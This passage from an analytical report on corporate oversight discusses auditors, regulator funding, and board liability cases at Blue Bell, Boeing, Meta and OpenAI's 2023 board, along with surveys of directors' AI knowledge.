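A government could also require several auditors for each company, which works well if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three auditors finds 60 out of 100 faults. If they miss faults independently, together they will overlook only about 6. But suppose they all trained in the same industry, where they learned to regard 20 of those faults as normal. Each could still find 60 by catching three-quarters of the other 80, yet together they would overlook about 21. A fourth auditor with the same training would hardly help, but one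 from another field might find some of the 20.

Publishing audits lets critics whom the regulator didn't choose examine them. If an auditor publishes its methods as well as its verdict, a researcher can point out that it never tested what happens at night. Some results have to stay secret, such as an exact method for fooling an age check or a way to make an AI model attack a bank. Companies that admit testers voluntarily may also share less if everything becomes public. This matters less to a regulator that can compel access, so the case for publishing is stronger for the European Commission than for the UK institute.

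Who pays for oversight also matters, but industry money doesn't always buy influence. Ofcom has funded its online safety work partly from radio spectrum fees, and it is moving to fees from the online services it regulates. Because the law requires these fees, a platform can't withhold them after an unwelcome finding. To set up the scheme, Ofcom had to establish the big companies' worldwide revenue, which also determines the largest fine it can impose on them. The auditors of the six American AI companies will have less protection if the companies can choose, pay and replace them. The White House could reduce that problem by having the companies pay into a common fund and letting someone else assign the auditors.

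## Case histories: boards of directors

A company's board of directors appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and in nearly every legal system it is responsible for the company's strategy and long-term performance, according to Judge and Talaulicar's *Board Involvement in the Strategic Decision Making Process*. Many boards delegate much of this work to full-time managers. Most directors of large companies also have other jobs, so they depend heavily on papers that the managers write.

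Some boards have even less control than this suggests. For *Differentiating control, monitoring and oversight*, Cullen and Brennan (2017) held 25 interviews and a focus group with directors of investment funds. They found that the firm that sets up a fund and finds its investors does the controlling and monitoring, leaving the board only oversight, and concluded that fund boards can't do all three. They extended this conclusion only to boards that have legal responsibility but little power, for example because a large shareholder holds the power, although Manheim and Homewood present it as a finding about company boards in general. Meta's board resembles these less powerful boards, since Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes and can replace directors who oppose him.

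### Ice cream and the duty to ask

Delaware law governs many American boards, because about two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated there. Since a 1996 judgment called *Caremark*, directors have had to make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting on the company's operations, and to pay attention to its reports. Shareholders can sue on the company's behalf if directors never set up such a system or deliberately ignored its reports. Even gross negligence isn't enough for liability, and the duty doesn't require directors to understand the technology.

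Few people expected a board to fail such an easy test before the Delaware Supreme Court heard a case against the ice cream maker Blue Bell. In 2015, listeria in the company's factories killed three people, and it recalled all its products. A shareholder, Jack Marchand, sued. In 2019 the court let the case proceed because, on the facts he alleged, the board had made no effort to stay informed about the danger. *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (Jones Day, 2019) quotes the ruling's description of that danger as "intrinsically critical to the company's business operation".

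According to Midpage's *Marchand II v. Barnhill*, Blue Bell's board had no food-safety committee and no procedure for receiving regular food-safety reports. Its minutes recorded no discussion of repeated positive tests for listeria. Blue Bell replied that it followed the regulations, had sanitation manuals and used outside testers. But managers had made those arrangements, and the court wanted to know what the directors had done to inform themselves. The directors could have asked at every meeting whether any test had found listeria, which takes no knowledge of microbiology.

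*Marchand v. Barnhill* went to trial in February 2026, the first case of this kind to do so (Bloomberg Law, *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability*, 2026). The former chief executive, Paul Kruse, testified that the company's leaders regularly reviewed food-safety inspection reports and that the board met monthly (Bloomberg Law, *Former Blue Bell CEO Defends Safety Practices*, 2026). But another executive, Andy Kollman, testified that Blue Bell had found possible listeria in its products in 2011, and that the chief executive had stopped further testing and sent the products out for sale (Bloomberg Law, *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing*, 2026). If Kollman is right, even a director who asked about listeria might have been told only that no recent test had found any.

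The trial ended in late March. According to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026), the directors were very likely to win because bad faith is so hard to prove, although their testimony had raised doubts about the company's reporting system.

### Boeing before and after it had a safety committee

Boeing's directors faced two lawsuits about aircraft safety, one from before they had a proper reporting system and one from after. The first followed two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software pushed the plane's nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor.

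In September 2021 Judge Morgan Zurn allowed the shareholders' claim to proceed. They alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that the board had no regular time for discussing it. Managers' reports dealt mostly with production and the effect on the business, and employees' safety complaints had no way to reach the directors. The board first held a call about the 2018 crash 25 days after it happened, and attendance was optional. A director can ask how many sensors a system relies on without being a software engineer, but only if the director knows that the system exists.

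Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to the company, not to the victims' families. According to *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026), Boeing also created an Aerospace Safety Committee and promised to have at least three directors with knowledge of aviation, engineering or product safety.

In January 2024, a panel covering an unused doorway blew off a Boeing aircraft at 15,000 feet. Workers had removed four bolts so that some rivets could be repaired, and hadn't put the bolts back. Nobody on the job that day had experience opening and closing these panels, and nobody inspected the work or recorded that the bolts had been removed. Seven passengers and a crew member had minor injuries.

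Shareholders sued again, and in August 2026 Zurn dismissed the case. This time the board had discussed safety at every meeting, and its new committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years. Directors had received reports on defective parts, debris left inside aircraft, repairs and faulty record-keeping, along with managers' plans for dealing with these problems. The shareholders called these reports red flags. Zurn found that none indicated continuing violations of the law or a threat to the company serious enough to trigger a duty to act.

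| | Blue Bell, before 2015 | Boeing, before the 2019 crash | Boeing, before January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board committee for safety | None | None | Yes, with expert members |
| Regular safety reports to the board | None | None | Several kinds |
| What the directors didn't hear about | Repeated positive tests for listeria | Safety warnings that managers had seen | Four missing bolts |
| What the judges decided | The claim could proceed | The claim could proceed | Dismissed |

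The first two columns give the shareholders' version, because judges at this stage largely accept the facts shareholders allege. The third column comes mainly from company records the shareholders obtained before suing.

The dismissal doesn't mean that the board oversaw safety well. Zurn had to decide whether the directors might have acted in bad faith, and the law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) summarised the standard as a good-faith effort, not infallibility. After the accident, investigators from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) alleged 97 failures to comply with its requirements.

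Boeing's directors knew that workers sometimes marked a step as complete when it wasn't, but they couldn't have learned about these four bolts from any report, because nobody had written down their removal. In December 2023, a month before the accident, the committee learned that employees had made fewer reports through an internal system for safety concerns than in the year before. The cause could have been fewer problems, or more employees who were afraid to speak. A director could have asked for an anonymous survey to find out which.

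The legal test gives boards good reason to set up reporting but much less reason to make sure directors understand the reports. A board that receives a hundred pages of safety data before each meeting is in a strong legal position even if its directors can't tell which page matters.

Delaware judges treat the risk of breaking a law differently from the risk of making a bad business decision. Blue Bell and Boeing both had to follow safety regulations. If no law limits what a recommender system may show a 13-year-old, a judge is more likely to leave her lost sleep to the directors' business judgement. Child-safety laws may therefore strengthen boards as well as regulators, since a director who ignores a legal duty takes a greater personal risk.

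Companies can partly escape these rules by reincorporating in another state. Texas law presumes that directors act in good faith, and shareholders there have to show fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of the law. Delaware itself has passed a law restricting shareholders' access to the internal documents they need to find out what the board knew.

### Directors and children's safety

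Shareholders have also sued Meta's directors. The largest settlement, $190 million, concerned the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained Facebook users' data. In March 2023, pension and investment funds sued Meta's leaders in Delaware over sex trafficking and child exploitation on its platforms, arguing that the board had failed to act on evidence of both.

Another shareholder, Matt Eisner, sued in federal court, saying that Meta had told investors too little about how it protected children. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in July 2024 because Eisner hadn't shown that shareholders lost money as a result. Parents whose children are harmed on Instagram can't rely on investors to raise the alarm, because investors' claims depend on their own losses. Investors have had more to complain about since the verdicts and the $17 billion settlement of 2026, which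 made harm to children expensive for Meta.

Britain gives boards more specific tasks. Under the child-protection codes that Ofcom brought into effect in July 2025, every service that children are likely to use should name a person who answers to its most senior governing body for keeping children safe. If the service has more than seven million monthly users in Britain, that body should review at least once a year how the company manages risks to children and watches for new ones. Large services with several kinds of risk should have an internal team that checks whether the safeguards work. A provider can depart from the codes if it shows that it meets its legal duties in another way.

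These measures would have filled the gap at Blue Bell, but they leave directors dependent on the company for information, because the accountable person and the internal team both work for it. A director could reduce this dependence by asking to see outsiders' tests of the product alongside the internal team's results. The reviews are also annual, and a social media feature can reach millions of children between one review and the next.

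### OpenAI's board in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who was then on the company's board, said in a podcast interview in May 2024 that the board had no advance notice and learned of the release on Twitter. She must have meant the outside directors, because chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever were also on the board.

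Toner also said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes on several occasions, and hadn't told it that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. The directors got some of their information from other people at the company. Sutskever later testified that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman for the independent directors, relying largely on screenshots from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

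On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman. It said he had not been "consistently candid" with it, and that this had hindered its work. Brockman resigned the same day. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed their letter. Altman returned within a week, and Toner, Sutskever and another director, Tasha McCauley, left the board.

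Bret Taylor, the new chair, and Lawrence Summers, another new director, gave a different account, writing that ChatGPT had been a research project built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal for the new board, interviewing dozens of people and examining more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's summary, published in March 2024, the firm found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only the summary, so outsiders can't check how the lawyers weighed the evidence.

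Lack of expertise explains little of this. Sutskever was one of the world's leading AI researchers, Adam D'Angelo had been Facebook's chief technology officer, and Toner was an AI policy researcher. The outside directors could have judged a plan to release ChatGPT if they had seen one. Nobody knows whether they would have objected, since few people even inside OpenAI expected it to become so popular.

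If Toner's account is right, the board lacked information that training in machine learning would not have given it. A rule requiring managers to notify the board before each public release would have helped more. But managers would still decide which releases were important enough to report, and Taylor and Summers's description suggests that they might have left out ChatGPT as a minor research project.

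By November 2023 the OpenAI board's greater weakness was its lack of power. It had the legal authority to dismiss Altman but couldn't make the decision last, because the employees could leave and Microsoft could hire them. The employees also had money at stake, since they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion. The board's position resembled that of Cullen and Brennan's fund boards, which are legally responsible while somebody else has the power. The directors also explained themselves so briefly that employees had little reason to side with them. Publishing more of their evidence might have helped, though it could also have exposed the people who had supplied it.

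OpenAI has since changed the board's membership and powers. Altman rejoined in March 2024 with three new directors from outside the company, and later appointments included Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning. In September 2024, Kolter became chair of a safety committee that can delay a release until the company has dealt with the committee's concerns. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California secured commitments that kept the committee under the non-profit foundation that controls the company. The power to delay a release is more practical than the power to dismiss the chief executive, because using it doesn't force employees to choose between him and the board. The committee still depends on the company's staff to tell it what a new model can do.

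### What directors know about AI

Most boards have no professor of machine learning. Walker, a non-executive director, and Fallon Smith, the founder of Fallon AI, collected several surveys on the subject in a 2026 article for accountants.

| Who ran the survey | Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, which sells auditing and consulting | Board directors worldwide | 66% had "limited to no knowledge" of AI |
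| Gartner, which sells research and advice | Non-executive directors, 2025 | 80% thought their board's practices inadequate for overseeing AI |
| EY, which sells auditing and consulting | Senior executives, 2025 | 72% had put AI into wide use, but only a third had rules for governing it |
| Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority, both public bodies | British financial firms, 2024 | 75% used AI, and 46% only partially understood it |

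Deloitte, Gartner and EY presumably paid for their own surveys, and all three can sell help to a worried board. This gives them a reason to ask questions that produce alarming answers, though the numbers aren't necessarily wrong. The directors also rated their own knowledge, and those who have just learned how complicated AI is may rate themselves lower than before. Deloitte's figure was 79 per cent in its previous survey, and the change since then might reflect real learning or just greater familiarity with chatbots.

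The British figure comes from public bodies and points to a different problem. When a director asks a manager how an AI system works, the manager may only partly understand it, often because another company built it. Teaching the director wouldn't help much if nobody in the firm can answer.

Walker and Fallon Smith suggest questions that a director can ask without knowing how an algorithm works, such as how many decisions a system makes each day, how many of these a person reviews, and what happens when the reviewers can't keep up. If a system makes 10,000 decisions a day and five reviewers can each check 100, people review at most 5 per cent of them. A director can also ask when the company's own measurements last revealed a problem, and how the company found out. If they have never revealed one, the measurements may be faulty.

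### Expert boards and profits

Advocates of putting technologists on boards often cite research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *It Pays to Have a Digitally Savvy Board* (2019), Peter Weill and colleagues used software to look for signs of digital experience in directors' biographies and other records. They counted a board as digitally savvy if at least three directors qualified. Among American companies with annual revenue above $1 billion, 24 per cent had such a board, and these companies grew faster and earned more on their assets. In a 2025 update, the researchers found that companies whose boards were savvy about both digital technology and AI had a return on equity (profit as a share of shareholders' stake) 10.9 percentage points higher than their peers'.

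Savvy directors may have caused some of the difference in performance, but successful companies also find it easier to recruit them. Suppose that 40 out of 100 companies are highly profitable, and that half of these attract a savvy board, compared with a sixth of the other 60. Then 20 of the 30 companies with savvy boards will be highly profitable (67 per cent), against 20 of the remaining 70 (29 per cent), even if the directors contribute nothing. Comparing companies within an industry removes some differences between them, but the more successful ones still find it easier to recruit savvy directors.

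Profit is also a poor measure of safety and can rise as safety falls. Safety features can reduce engagement, which advertising revenue depends on, as Volichenko's testimony about Instagram's defaults suggested. A board that understood this could have used its knowledge to protect either teenagers or revenue. At least until the lawsuits began, the company would have scored better on the MIT researchers' measures if the board had protected revenue.

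A more relevant study would compare accidents, recalls or harm to users at similar companies with and without expert directors. It would also have to record what those directors were told, because Boeing's safety committee had the right experts in January 2024 and still had no way of knowing about the bolts.
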